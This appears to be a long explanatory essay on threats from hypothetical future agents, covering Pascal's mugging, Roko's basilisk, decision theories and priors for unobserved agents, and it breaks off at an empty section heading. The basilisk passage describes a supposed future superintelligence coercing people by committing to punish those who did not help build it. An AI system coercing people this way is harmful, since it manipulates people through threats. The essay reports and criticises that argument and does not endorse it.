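# Threats from Hypothetical Future Agents: How Probable to Think Them and How to Respond

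## What a threat from a hypothetical future agent is

A threat from a hypothetical future agent is a supposed reason to act now that depends on an agent nobody has observed. The agent may never exist, but if it does, it will cause enormous harm unless you meet some demand. It might be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, or it might be whoever runs the computer simulation you could be living in. The reasoning is meant to apply even if the agent is unlikely, because the threatened harm is so large that a minute probability of it outweighs what you would lose by giving in.

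Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God has the same structure. Pascal argued that belief is the better bet because a believer gains heaven if right and loses only some time and effort if wrong. Critics have objected, among other things, to the infinite reward, because infinite values are hard to reason with. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) recounts that the modern cases keep much of Pascal's reasoning but replace the infinite stake with a finite one. These cases belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen.

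### Two cases

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The paper's title has become the name of the problem. The number is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, a shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many layers, and the stranger's number has one more arrow. He offers no evidence except his word. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. He was troubled by the thought of a machine that multiplies probabilities by stakes exactly as programmed, with no instinct to dismiss the threat.

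In the other case, nobody states the threat. In July 2010 a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, a community blog that regularly discussed Yudkowsky's ideas on AI and decision theory, that a future superintelligence with good aims might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reduce it. The prospect of punishment would push such people to donate, making the AI more likely to come into existence. Readers came to call the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put you in danger. Commenters broadly rejected it, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past.

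### Threats, warnings and bluffs

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, defines a threat as a speech act in which one party tells another that it will intentionally cause or allow some harm unless the other does something or refrains from it. The stranger with his five dollars fits this definition, but Roko's AI does not, because it has told nobody anything. According to the article, someone who learns of the penalty in another way, such as by overhearing a conversation, has not received a threat.

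In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller reaches much the same conclusion using game theory. He treats a threat as a move meant to make the other player accept that the game has changed, so that an attractive option now carries a penalty. In his example, Wedge and Biggs both want the last slice of pizza. Wedge threatens Biggs if she says she will punch him for taking it. If she says only that she loves pizza, she hasn't threatened him, even if Biggs is paranoid enough to expect a punch and leaves the slice alone for that reason.

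Defenders of the basilisk would say that it differs from Biggs's paranoia because the future AI means people to work out its intentions. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) counts tacit bargaining as bargaining. In the tacit kind, adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, and each knows that the other is doing so. The LessWrong account of Roko's argument extends this to agents who live at different times. Alice lives now, and Bob will exist later. Alice knows Bob's program exactly, and the program does things she dislikes unless she has left him a large sum of money. Bob does not need to say anything if Alice can work out what he would do. This is usually called an acausal threat, meaning one that the target only infers, by reasoning about an agent with which she has no causal contact. The weak point is that a real person, unlike Alice, has no copy of Bob's program,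 and so must imagine the agent, its wishes and its demand without being able to check them. The target of a spoken threat at least has an utterance to weigh as evidence.

A warning also tells someone about a future harm, but the harm does not depend on the speaker's will. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* gives Martin Gunderson's example of a dancer who tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. He is warning her if he says he will do it by accident, and threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose. By this test, Roko issued a warning. He was not going to punish anyone, and he concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way. People who pass the basilisk on are also reporting a danger, correctly or not, and their listeners can ask how they know.

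A bluffer threatens without intending to follow through. The article on diplomacy still classes bluffs as threats, because the bluffer wants to appear committed to a future course of conduct in a way that others will take into account. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong, and wrong in a different way, than a deliberately false warning about some other source of harm. The target of either must judge how probable the harm is and whether anything she does will change it.

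### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam has a credence of 0.9 that she will pass if she studies and 0.2 that she will pass if she does not.

New evidence should change credences by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

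odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Your prior is your credence before you see the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the student's prior for a hard exam paper is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and a friend in the year above tells her that the paper will be hard. In this invented example, he would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were not, because older students enjoy frightening younger ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and her credence becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. If he were certain to say it either way, the ratio would be 1 and her credence would stay at 0.2.

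To choose, she also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is to her. Schwarz sets passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

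Studying for an exam changes a student's probability of passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a tempting argument that ignores this and treats the result as fixed. On that argument, studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not bother. The target of a threat must likewise distinguish two probabilities of the outcome, one for each thing she might do.

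### When compliance pays

Let c be the cost of complying with a demand and H the size of the threatened harm, in the same units. Let p_r be the probability that you suffer the harm if you refuse, and p_c the probability that you suffer it if you comply. Refusing then has an expected cost of p_r × H. Complying costs c for certain plus p_c × H, since payment may not buy safety. Compliance is the cheaper course only if

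(p_r − p_c) × H > c

The term in brackets is the amount by which paying reduces the probability of harm. If the two probabilities are equal, the term is zero and you have no reason to pay, however large the harm. If paying lowers the probability at all, a large enough H makes paying look right. For example, when the harm is a trillion times the cost, any reduction greater than one in a trillion is enough.

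*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* states the condition more simply: the expected loss from punishment must exceed the resources demanded. In its example, somebody who claims to control the universe threatens to wipe out paperclips on a cosmic scale, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips hands over a small sum even if the probability that the threat is credible is only 10⁻¹². This version in effect sets p_c to zero. Yudkowsky's first readers saw that it might not be zero. One asked why refusing to hand over the five dollars should make the deaths any likelier than paying, and remarked that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, set off a catastrophe in our simulators' world, yet nobody avoids typing it. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Their disagreement is entirely about p_r − p_c, and because this difference is multiplied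 by 3^^^^3 lives, even a tiny one determines whether to pay.

The inequality also helps explain two remarks in the literature on coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" does not seem intended to motivate its hearer. The hearer cannot control the rain, so p_r equals p_c. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* reports Schelling's view that a threatener must visibly prefer not to carry out the penalty. If he seems to want the harm for its own sake, the target will expect it whatever she does, and has no reason to give in.

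Four things must all be true for a refusal to lead to the harm, and p_r is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Condition | In the mugging | With a future AI | Invented value for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exists | The stranger really has such powers | Somebody builds such an AI | 1 in 100 |
| It can identify you | He is looking at you | It can find out who knew of the argument and what they did | 1 in 100 |
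| It makes this demand | He has just made it | Its policy is to punish this refusal, rather than some other act or none | 1 in 1,000 |
| It carries out the threat | He kills the people after you walk away | It spends resources on punishing a past choice | 1 in 100 |

The values in the last column are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Their product, p_r, is one in a billion. Suppose the demand would cost you $1,000 and you value escaping the harm at $2 trillion. In the simple version of the test, where p_c is zero, refusing has an expected cost of $2,000, so you should pay. But some threateners would take the payment and do the harm anyway, and other conceivable agents would punish people for giving in. If that puts p_c at 6 in 10 billion, the difference between p_r and p_c is 4 in 10 billion, the protection is worth $800, and you should refuse. If the harm were ten times as large, you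 should pay again, even though you have learned nothing new about the agent. Suppose instead that all of p_c comes from agents that punish those who pay, and that the chance of carrying out the threat is 1 in 1,000. Then p_r drops to 1 in 10 billion, below p_c, and paying makes the harm more likely.

A spoken threat almost completely settles the two middle conditions, while an inferred one leaves all four open. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) splits the probability for a stranger in much this way. A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and will also keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. This implies a one-in-ten chance that the mugger would keep his promise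 if he had the powers. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The inequality also applies to offers, with a change of sign, since the payer hopes to raise the probability of a benefit. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that a successful promise has to be kept, while a successful threat is never carried out. A mugger who promises happy days must produce them or be exposed as a liar. A mugger who makes threats can collect five dollars from everyone who gives in, without any of them finding out whether he could have harmed anybody.

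### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

Both p_r and p_c contain an "if", and decision theorists disagree about what it means. Their standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds £1,000. A black box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the black box alone or take both. A demon with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already prepared the black box. She put the million in it if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

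A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence about the outcome. Schwarz supposes that you are 95% confident of finding the £1,000,000 if you take one box and 5% confident if you take both. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = £950,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = £51,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box and leaves the £1,000.

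Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The demon has already acted, so your choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Let q be your credence that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more for any q, so a follower of CDT takes both.

The compliance inequality also applies to this puzzle, with the forgone £1,000 as the cost and the million as the stake. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for EDT and zero for CDT.

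Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly all the winners took one box. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the people who left with £1,000 never had a chance to get the million. They add that a friend who could see inside the black box would advise you to take both boxes whether it was full or empty. Schwarz finds no consensus after more than fifty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a partial compromise in which a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to train yourself beforehand to take one box, but still hold that doing so is irrational when the moment comes.

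Under logical decision theories, you choose the output of your decision procedure that has the best results everywhere that somebody runs or predicts that procedure, rather than the act that brings the best news or has the best physical effects. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory were early versions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares a person and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. When a follower of functional decision theory imagines taking both boxes, she must also imagine that the demon's model of her took both, so she takes one.

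EDT leads to the same choice here, but the two theories differ on a second puzzle, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple follower of EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent smokes, because the lesion does not contain a model of her reasoning and so nothing about it depends on her decision. They concede that the main drawback of their theory is that the agent has to ask what would follow if a fixed mathematical function gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to answer such questions.

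The choice of decision theory matters for both the threatener and the target. If Bob follows CDT, he sees nothing to gain from punishing Alice for a past choice, and Alice knows this because she can read his program. If he follows a logical decision theory, he may treat his conduct and her prediction of it as the output of one procedure, which gives him a possible motive to punish. Alice can use the same kind of reasoning against him. A threatener who can predict that she will refuse has little reason to make the demand, so her policy of refusing may alter the third condition in the table before Bob exists.

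## Prior probabilities for agents nobody has observed

The 1-in-100 chance that a threatening AI will one day exist was an invented number. Applying the compliance inequality to a real decision requires a better estimate, but there are no records of how often superintelligences punish people who refuse to cooperate, or of how many worlds are simulations whose owners accept bribes. Computer scientists have a general rule for setting a prior without such records. The rule works well for prediction, but Yudkowsky devised Pascal's mugging to show what goes wrong when the same prior is used in an expected utility calculation.

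### Weighing hypotheses by length

Ray Solomonoff published a rule for assigning prior probabilities in 1964. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that generates possible observations, and he gave shorter programs more weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long has a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. This is the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no valid program begins with another valid program, the weights cannot add up to more than 1.

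To predict the next observation, you multiply the probability each program gives it by that program's weight, then add up the results. As evidence comes in, programs that predicted badly lose weight to those that predicted well. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) presents this as the solution to the problem of the unknown prior, at least for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a result of Hutter's that supports the claim. On any yes-or-no sequence that a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, however long the sequence runs.

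Nobody can calculate the prior exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the programs that will eventually stop producing predictions, so the mixture has to include them all, and a computer can only approximate it from below.

The penalty for length is severe by everyday standards. *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky's later essay on the mugging, gives the example of a 20-bit hypothesis. Its prior is 1 in 1,048,576, so you need a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds. But evidence that strong is common. If you toss a coin 20 times and write down the results, you will believe in a sequence you would have given a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

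The length of an English description is a poor guide to K. "Thor did it" is shorter than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulates a thunder god's mind is much longer than one that solves the equations. The mugger's "magic powers from outside the Matrix" are also more complex than they sound, because a full description has to cover the laws of the outer world, its computers, and the state of mind that leads the mugger to ask for five dollars.

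### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

Suppose that full description takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters. The prior is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. If the threat were to kill everyone on Earth, fewer than 10¹⁰ people, the expected loss would be under 10⁻²⁹¹ lives, and you could ignore the threat.

The stranger threatens 3^^^^3 people instead. Even 3^^4, a tower of only four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits.

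Multiplying 3^^4 by 10⁻³⁰¹ removes about 301 of its 3.6 trillion digits. The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, is incomparably larger, so the same multiplication makes no noticeable difference to it. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considers a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this probability still gives more or less 3^^^^3.

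The mismatch arises because a short program can compute these numbers. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 takes one more arrow. If that adds 10 bits to the description, the prior falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor. A stranger whose threat fails can therefore always raise the expected harm by adding another arrow.

Not every large number has this effect. A hypothesis more than 332 bits long already has a prior below one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰). Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the stranger's story is at least that complex, so the ordinary complexity prior can offset a threat to a googol people. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset it, the story would have to be around a googol bits long, which is 100 billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem therefore starts with numbers built from about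 two exponentiations. The 1,000 quadrillion happy days offered by Bostrom's mugger are too few to cause it.

Yudkowsky holds that hypotheses about what anyone might do with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe cause no special difficulty. On this view, a future superintelligence confined to our universe cannot produce the runaway arithmetic, although it can still threaten a harm large enough to pass the compliance test. Someone who runs our universe from outside is not limited in this way.

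### Expected utilities that do not exist

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that under fairly general assumptions, an agent with this kind of prior cannot calculate the expected utility of anything, including choices unrelated to the mugger's bet.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as an unknown function. The agent puts in a number, which stands for an act, and gets a number back. It has tried finitely many inputs already and is considering a new one. He makes these assumptions:

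- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the data so far.
- Some computable formula gives a positive lower bound on each of those probabilities. The probabilities themselves need not be computable. A prior of the 2⁻ᴷ type meets this condition, because the length of any program you have for a hypothesis sets a floor under its weight.
- Utility depends on the output and has no limit in size, and some computable function that also has no limit stays at or below it in absolute value.

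The expected utility of the new input is the sum of each hypothesis's probability times its utility. De Blanc proved that this sum does not converge.

The proof relies on a sequence B(n) that no computable function can stay above. To define B(n), list all programs in order, run the first n on the new input, ignore those that never halt, and take the largest output. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó defined in 1962 as records set by small programs that eventually halt. If a computable function F stayed above B, you could write a program that finds its own position n in the list and outputs F(n) + 1. B(n) would then be at least F(n) + 1, a contradiction. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

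For each record-setting program, de Blanc then builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and, on the new input, yields a utility at least as large in absolute value as the record. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink, but some computable function bounds how fast, and the records exceed that function infinitely often. Whenever they do, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. For example, if such a hypothesis has a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹, its utility is at least 10³⁰¹ in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge.

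The probabilities still add up properly, and so do the agent's predictions, because no hypothesis can contribute more than its own weight to a prediction. The expected utilities, however, are undefined for every untried act, whether or not a stranger has made a threat. This includes both paying and refusing, so the agent cannot subtract one expected utility from the other.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and that judges each policy by the infinite sequence of perceptions it produces. If utility has no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility has no lower limit, it is undefined or minus infinity, and if utility has neither limit, it is undefined. Experience does not help, because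 the hypotheses that cause the problem fit the agent's entire history, so the evidence never lowers their probability.

In his second paper, de Blanc assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as though you cared about your perception of your family and not about your family. He calls this assumption philosophically questionable. The theorem as stated doesn't cover someone who cares about 3^^^^3 strangers she will never see, though de Blanc suspects that it generalises. According to LessWrong's reference entry on the mugging, people sometimes cite him as having shown that any agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent, which nobody has demonstrated. De Blanc himself gives a counterexample in which the utility of a sequence is its own Kolmogorov complexity. Utility then has no upper limit, but every policy has a finite expected utility. The theorem doesn't apply to this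 utility function because no program can compute it.

The other solutions he lists are to bound the utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest, or to leave some computable environments out of the hypothesis space. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with maximising expected reward, still has an optimal policy whatever continuous utility function replaces the reward. This does not contradict de Blanc, because a continuous function on histories built from finitely many possible actions and perceptions is always bounded. The remaining proposals in this section change the prior instead of the utility function.

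### Charging for time and space

Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program but not on how long it runs or how much memory it uses. The obvious fix is to penalize those as well, for example by setting the weight of a hypothesis to 2⁻ᴷ divided by the number of steps its program takes. Simulating 3^^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps, so the stranger's story gets a weight of at most 2⁻ᴷ/3^^^^3. Multiplying by the number of victims gives an expected loss of at most 2⁻ᴷ lives. With K at 1,000, that is about 10⁻³⁰¹ of a life, and the stranger can't raise this bound by adding arrows to the number.

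In 2007, Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for the computation they require. He called this a hack that solves the problem and asked whether it was true, since a prior should reflect what the world is likely to be like. Such a penalty lowers the probability of any large universe, including the one astronomers describe. A universe whose galaxies were tiny lights on a painted backdrop would need less computation, and a coarse simulation of your own mind with no physics underneath would need even less.

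An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the computation a simulation needs is proportional to the number of atoms in it. The solar system has roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms and the visible universe 10⁸⁰, so simulating the whole universe takes 10²³ times as much computation as simulating a solar system with a backdrop, which lowers its prior by the same factor. Suppose also that the backdrop program needs 50 extra bits to fake the light from the galaxies, which lowers its prior by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The backdrop is still about 10⁸ times more probable than real galaxies. Better telescopes cannot correct this if the program fakes their images too, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations and the likelihood ratio is 1.

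You could weaken the penalty until it is compatible with astronomy, but the stranger's number grows so quickly that a mild penalty would not offset it. For instance, a penalty based on the logarithm of the running time would divide the prior of 3^^^^3 victims by a number too large to write down, but that prior multiplied by the number of victims would still be astronomically large.

### The leverage penalty

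Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested a different way to reduce the prior probability in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He proposed penalising hypotheses on which you are in an unusual position to affect many people who cannot affect you in the same way. A hypothesis would not be penalised just for implying a large universe.

Yudkowsky at first read Hanson's point as an arbitrary discount on the probability of outcomes in which many people get hurt, and he had already argued against discounts of that kind. The physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable, since greater harm does not make an event less likely. He changed his mind when another commenter, Michael Vassar, said that Hanson's point was provable. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they cannot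 all have sole control over one another's lives, so nearly all of them must be among the controlled.

In the simplest case, one person out of N decides the fate of all the others. If you were equally likely to be any of them, the chance that you are the one who decides is 1/N. Your expected stake is then N lives × 1/N, or one life, regardless of N. Yudkowsky's more careful version in *Pascal's Muggle* allows for shared responsibility. If each person's fate depends on at most 10 major decisions, and at most 10 people are responsible for each decision, then at most 100 people can have that degree of power over all N. The chance of being one of them is at most 100/N, so the expected stake is at most 100 lives.

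The leverage penalty has to be combined with the penalty for complexity. With a leverage penalty alone, a stranger who offers to save N lives for five dollars is still offering one expected life for five dollars, and he might accept a penny. The sum over all hypotheses would also still diverge, since a 1/N chance of N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of N + 1 lives and so on each add one expected life. With both penalties, a story of 1,000 bits adds at most 100 × 10⁻³⁰¹ = 10⁻²⁹⁹ expected lives, and longer stories add so much less that Yudkowsky expects the total to converge.

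The stranger might escape the penalty by adding that his 3^^^^3 victims will all know they are powerless. You do not know yourself to be powerless, so if his story is true, you must be the one in control. Yudkowsky's answer in 2007 was to consider the whole class of scenarios in which anyone has such power, since almost every mind in that class is a potential victim. A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction does not allow this, because it has to weigh each scenario separately, including the stranger's, and his extra clause adds only a few bits to the description. Including the penalty would mean changing the prior, and a further comment said that the changed prior would require accepting Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which holds that being among the earliest humans is evidence that there will not be vastly many later ones. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept.

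Vassar raised another difficulty, in which the stranger threatens to build a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If you could never have been a pig, counting the people you might have been doesn't lower the threat's probability, but the pigs' suffering still matters. A threat to kill one giant mind, worth as much morally as 3^^^^3 human ones, raises the same problem. Yudkowsky later answered by counting points in the network of causes and effects instead of people. If a network has N points, very few of them can have a unique influence over all the rest.

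That change matters for Roko's basilisk, where the person who suffers is the one who refused. Counting people doesn't lower the threat's probability, because only one person is involved. If we count causal points instead, a punishment lasting 3^^^3 years contains an enormous number of moments that all depend on one earlier choice, so the chance of finding yourself at the moment of choice is correspondingly small. Either count barely lowers the probability of a punishment of ordinary length.

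Wei Dai proposed a similar calculation for values in 2007. He gave each person a moral weight that falls with the number of bits needed to specify that person, so that the total weight of everyone in a universe cannot exceed the universe's prior. Yudkowsky asked whether he could make his own life more valuable by putting a huge, distinctive arrow in orbit pointing at him, since this would make him easier to specify. Dai agreed that this was a serious problem but noted that the arrow would raise the weight of everyone nearby by almost the same factor.

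### Evidence that cannot be strong enough

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) describes what a leverage penalty might do to someone who applied it strictly. A stranger offers to save a googolplex people for five dollars, and you refuse because the penalty gives his claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself at a keyboard. You still refuse, because you can now believe that he runs the simulation you live in, but not that your five dollars will save a googolplex people.

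The refusal follows from Bayes' rule. To raise odds of one in a googolplex to even odds, you need a likelihood ratio of a googolplex to one, or around a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory data could supply a ratio of at most 10 to the power 10²⁶, which is far too small. The possibility of hallucination sets a more basic limit. If there is a chance e that your neurons would produce the same experience when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/e, which is far less than a googolplex.

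In a second example, the difficulty arises in science. A colleague finds simple equations that account for dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. But if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex lives, and people on Earth today can prevent those lives by destroying themselves. The equations would give you enormous leverage, so you reject them. This is a serious drawback in a method of guarding against street swindlers, since it makes a well-tested physical theory unbelievable because of what somebody might one day build with it.

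Defenders of the penalty can say that disbelief is the right response when the numbers are this large. Suppose only one person in 10¹⁰⁰ hallucinates a torn sky and a stranger with an offer. Among a googolplex people, the number who hallucinate it still has about a googol digits, while at most 100 people really have the power. Anyone who sees the scene and believes the offer is therefore almost certainly deluded. On this reading, the penalty enforces consistency by requiring your experiences to be as rare, in the universe you believe in, as the influence you claim to have.

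People can get enough evidence to overcome this penalty when the stakes are no larger than the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ humans so far have been in a position to affect that future. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to offset. The eyes send the brain roughly a megabit a second, so looking around a room provides enough evidence if simulated or deluded copies of ordinary human experience are rare enough. The penalty therefore gives no general reason to dismiss large stakes within our own universe, including the risk of human extinction.

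Another reply is to pay without believing. Suppose the sky opens, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of a billion to one. The probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected billion lives for five dollars. Your response then depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the stranger names. Yudkowsky found this sensible as behaviour but was uneasy about handing over money while putting the chance of doing any good at 10⁹/3^^^3. The result also depends on leaving out a penalty for the story's complexity. If that penalty is a further 10⁻³⁰¹, a ratio of a billion leaves only 10⁻²⁹² expected lives, and you would need about 1,000 bits of evidence to expect to save one life. The senses can supply a thousand bits, so the combined prior makes it hard, but not impossible, to persuade you to pay.

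Yudkowsky preferred to let the evidence overturn the prior. If you gave something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence for it of 10¹⁰ to one, he thought you should suspect that you set the prior badly or that the evidence is weaker than it looks, rather than simply move to 10⁻⁹⁰. A reasoner with good priors would almost never meet such a case. His imagined stranger replies that if a torn sky would persuade you, your credence now must already be much higher than 1/3^^^3. This holds for an ideal reasoner, whose credence in a claim must be at least the chance of seeing the evidence times the credence they would have after seeing it. If you give the torn sky a chance of 10⁻²⁰ and would then believe the claim at 1%, your credence today should be at least 10⁻²².

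Yudkowsky concedes the incoherence and defends it. People and machines have limited computing power and have not worked out everything their beliefs imply, so they may revise a prior when something they thought impossible happens, but they need not revise it just because somebody asks them to imagine it happening. This protects you in the usual case, where a stranger offers only a story. The defense gives no rule for how far to revise once there is real evidence, and he admits that this part is underspecified.

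*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) rejects the leverage penalty as a crude hack that bends beliefs to fit a utility function. The post assigns a much higher probability to the stranger being genuine. It still favors refusing him as a matter of policy, because paying would attract impostors, but would pay once the sky opens. A critic in the comments answered that, without a leverage penalty, the harm from attracting impostors is trivial beside a small chance of saving a googolplex lives. The author then granted that, before meeting any stranger, he would have to treat such offers as a negligible source of value, and that his probability at that stage "really is that low". This comes close to accepting the penalty that the post rejects.

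Yudkowsky still had no better candidate than the combined penalty. He described a reality it would fit, in which each universe receives an amount of existence that depends on the length of its program and divides that amount among everything inside it. He did not claim that our reality is like this. He first called the problem semi-open and later changed this to wide open.

### Why not zero?

Under the principle of regularity, every hypothesis that could be true should get a credence above zero, which rules out the simpler option of giving the threatening agent a prior of exactly zero. One version of the principle is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they were mistaken. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero multiplied by anything finite is zero, so no evidence could raise a prior of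 zero, not even a tear in the sky or a confession from the simulator's own engineers. The reasoner in *Pascal's Muggle* remarks that odds of a googolplex to one against a hypothesis have much the same effect, so a strict leverage penalty technically satisfies regularity but defeats its purpose.

In probability theory, a possible event can have zero probability. If you toss a fair coin forever, every infinite sequence has probability zero, yet one of them will occur. This happens because there are too many sequences for each to have a positive probability. But computer programs can be numbered first, second, third and so on, so we can give every one a positive probability. Anyone who assigns a hypothesis zero probability therefore needs some other reason.

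Physics cannot rule out the threat in *Pascal's Mugging*. One reader noted that, on straightforward assumptions, 3^^^^3 people could not fit into the part of the universe that anyone can influence, which would make the threat impossible. But he also saw that the stranger claims to be outside our physics, which is no guide to what lies beyond it. If you are 99.9999% sure that nothing does, you still have a one-in-a-million credence that something does, which is the credence the argument needs.

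*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite side and treats it as obvious that refusing a Pascalian mugger is not irrational. It holds that the most promising justification for refusing is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, or certainty if he claims he can do infinite harm. The post thus starts from the right choice and works back to the credence that would support it. A critic can object that the amount of harm a claim describes is no evidence that the claim is false. A defender can reply that the alternatives, which change the rule for choosing, have severe problems of their own. The post also concedes that lowering the prior for large stakes would still permit some reckless gambles, because credences might fall too slowly as the stakes grow.

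De Blanc's suggestion of a smaller hypothesis space rejects regularity on a larger scale, since it gives every excluded environment a prior of zero. Excluding just the stranger's story would not help, because the proof of his theorem constructs infinitely many other hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Excluding every hypothesis with stakes above some ceiling would work, but it has the same effect on choice as bounding utility and adds the claim that larger stakes are impossible.

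Obeying regularity does not guarantee that an agent will learn, either. Solomonoff's rule does not specify which programming language to measure length in, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that this choice can determine how AIXI acts. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that gives every computable environment some weight and yet makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the future rewards it expects from doing so do not fall too close to zero. A predictor that only observes will eventually correct a bad prior, but AIXI's actions affect which evidence it sees, and it may never try the one that would show its prior to be wrong. A machine that started out convinced that it must pay every threatener could keep paying and never find out what happens to those who refuse, even if it gave every alternative a positive credence.

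## Why these credences are hard to set

People who receive a threat cannot run Solomonoff's rule, so they have to judge the probability themselves, much as an insurer or a safety engineer would. Such judgement works reasonably well for engines and bridges, but there is much less evidence to base it on when nobody has observed the agent.

### Nothing to count and nothing to check

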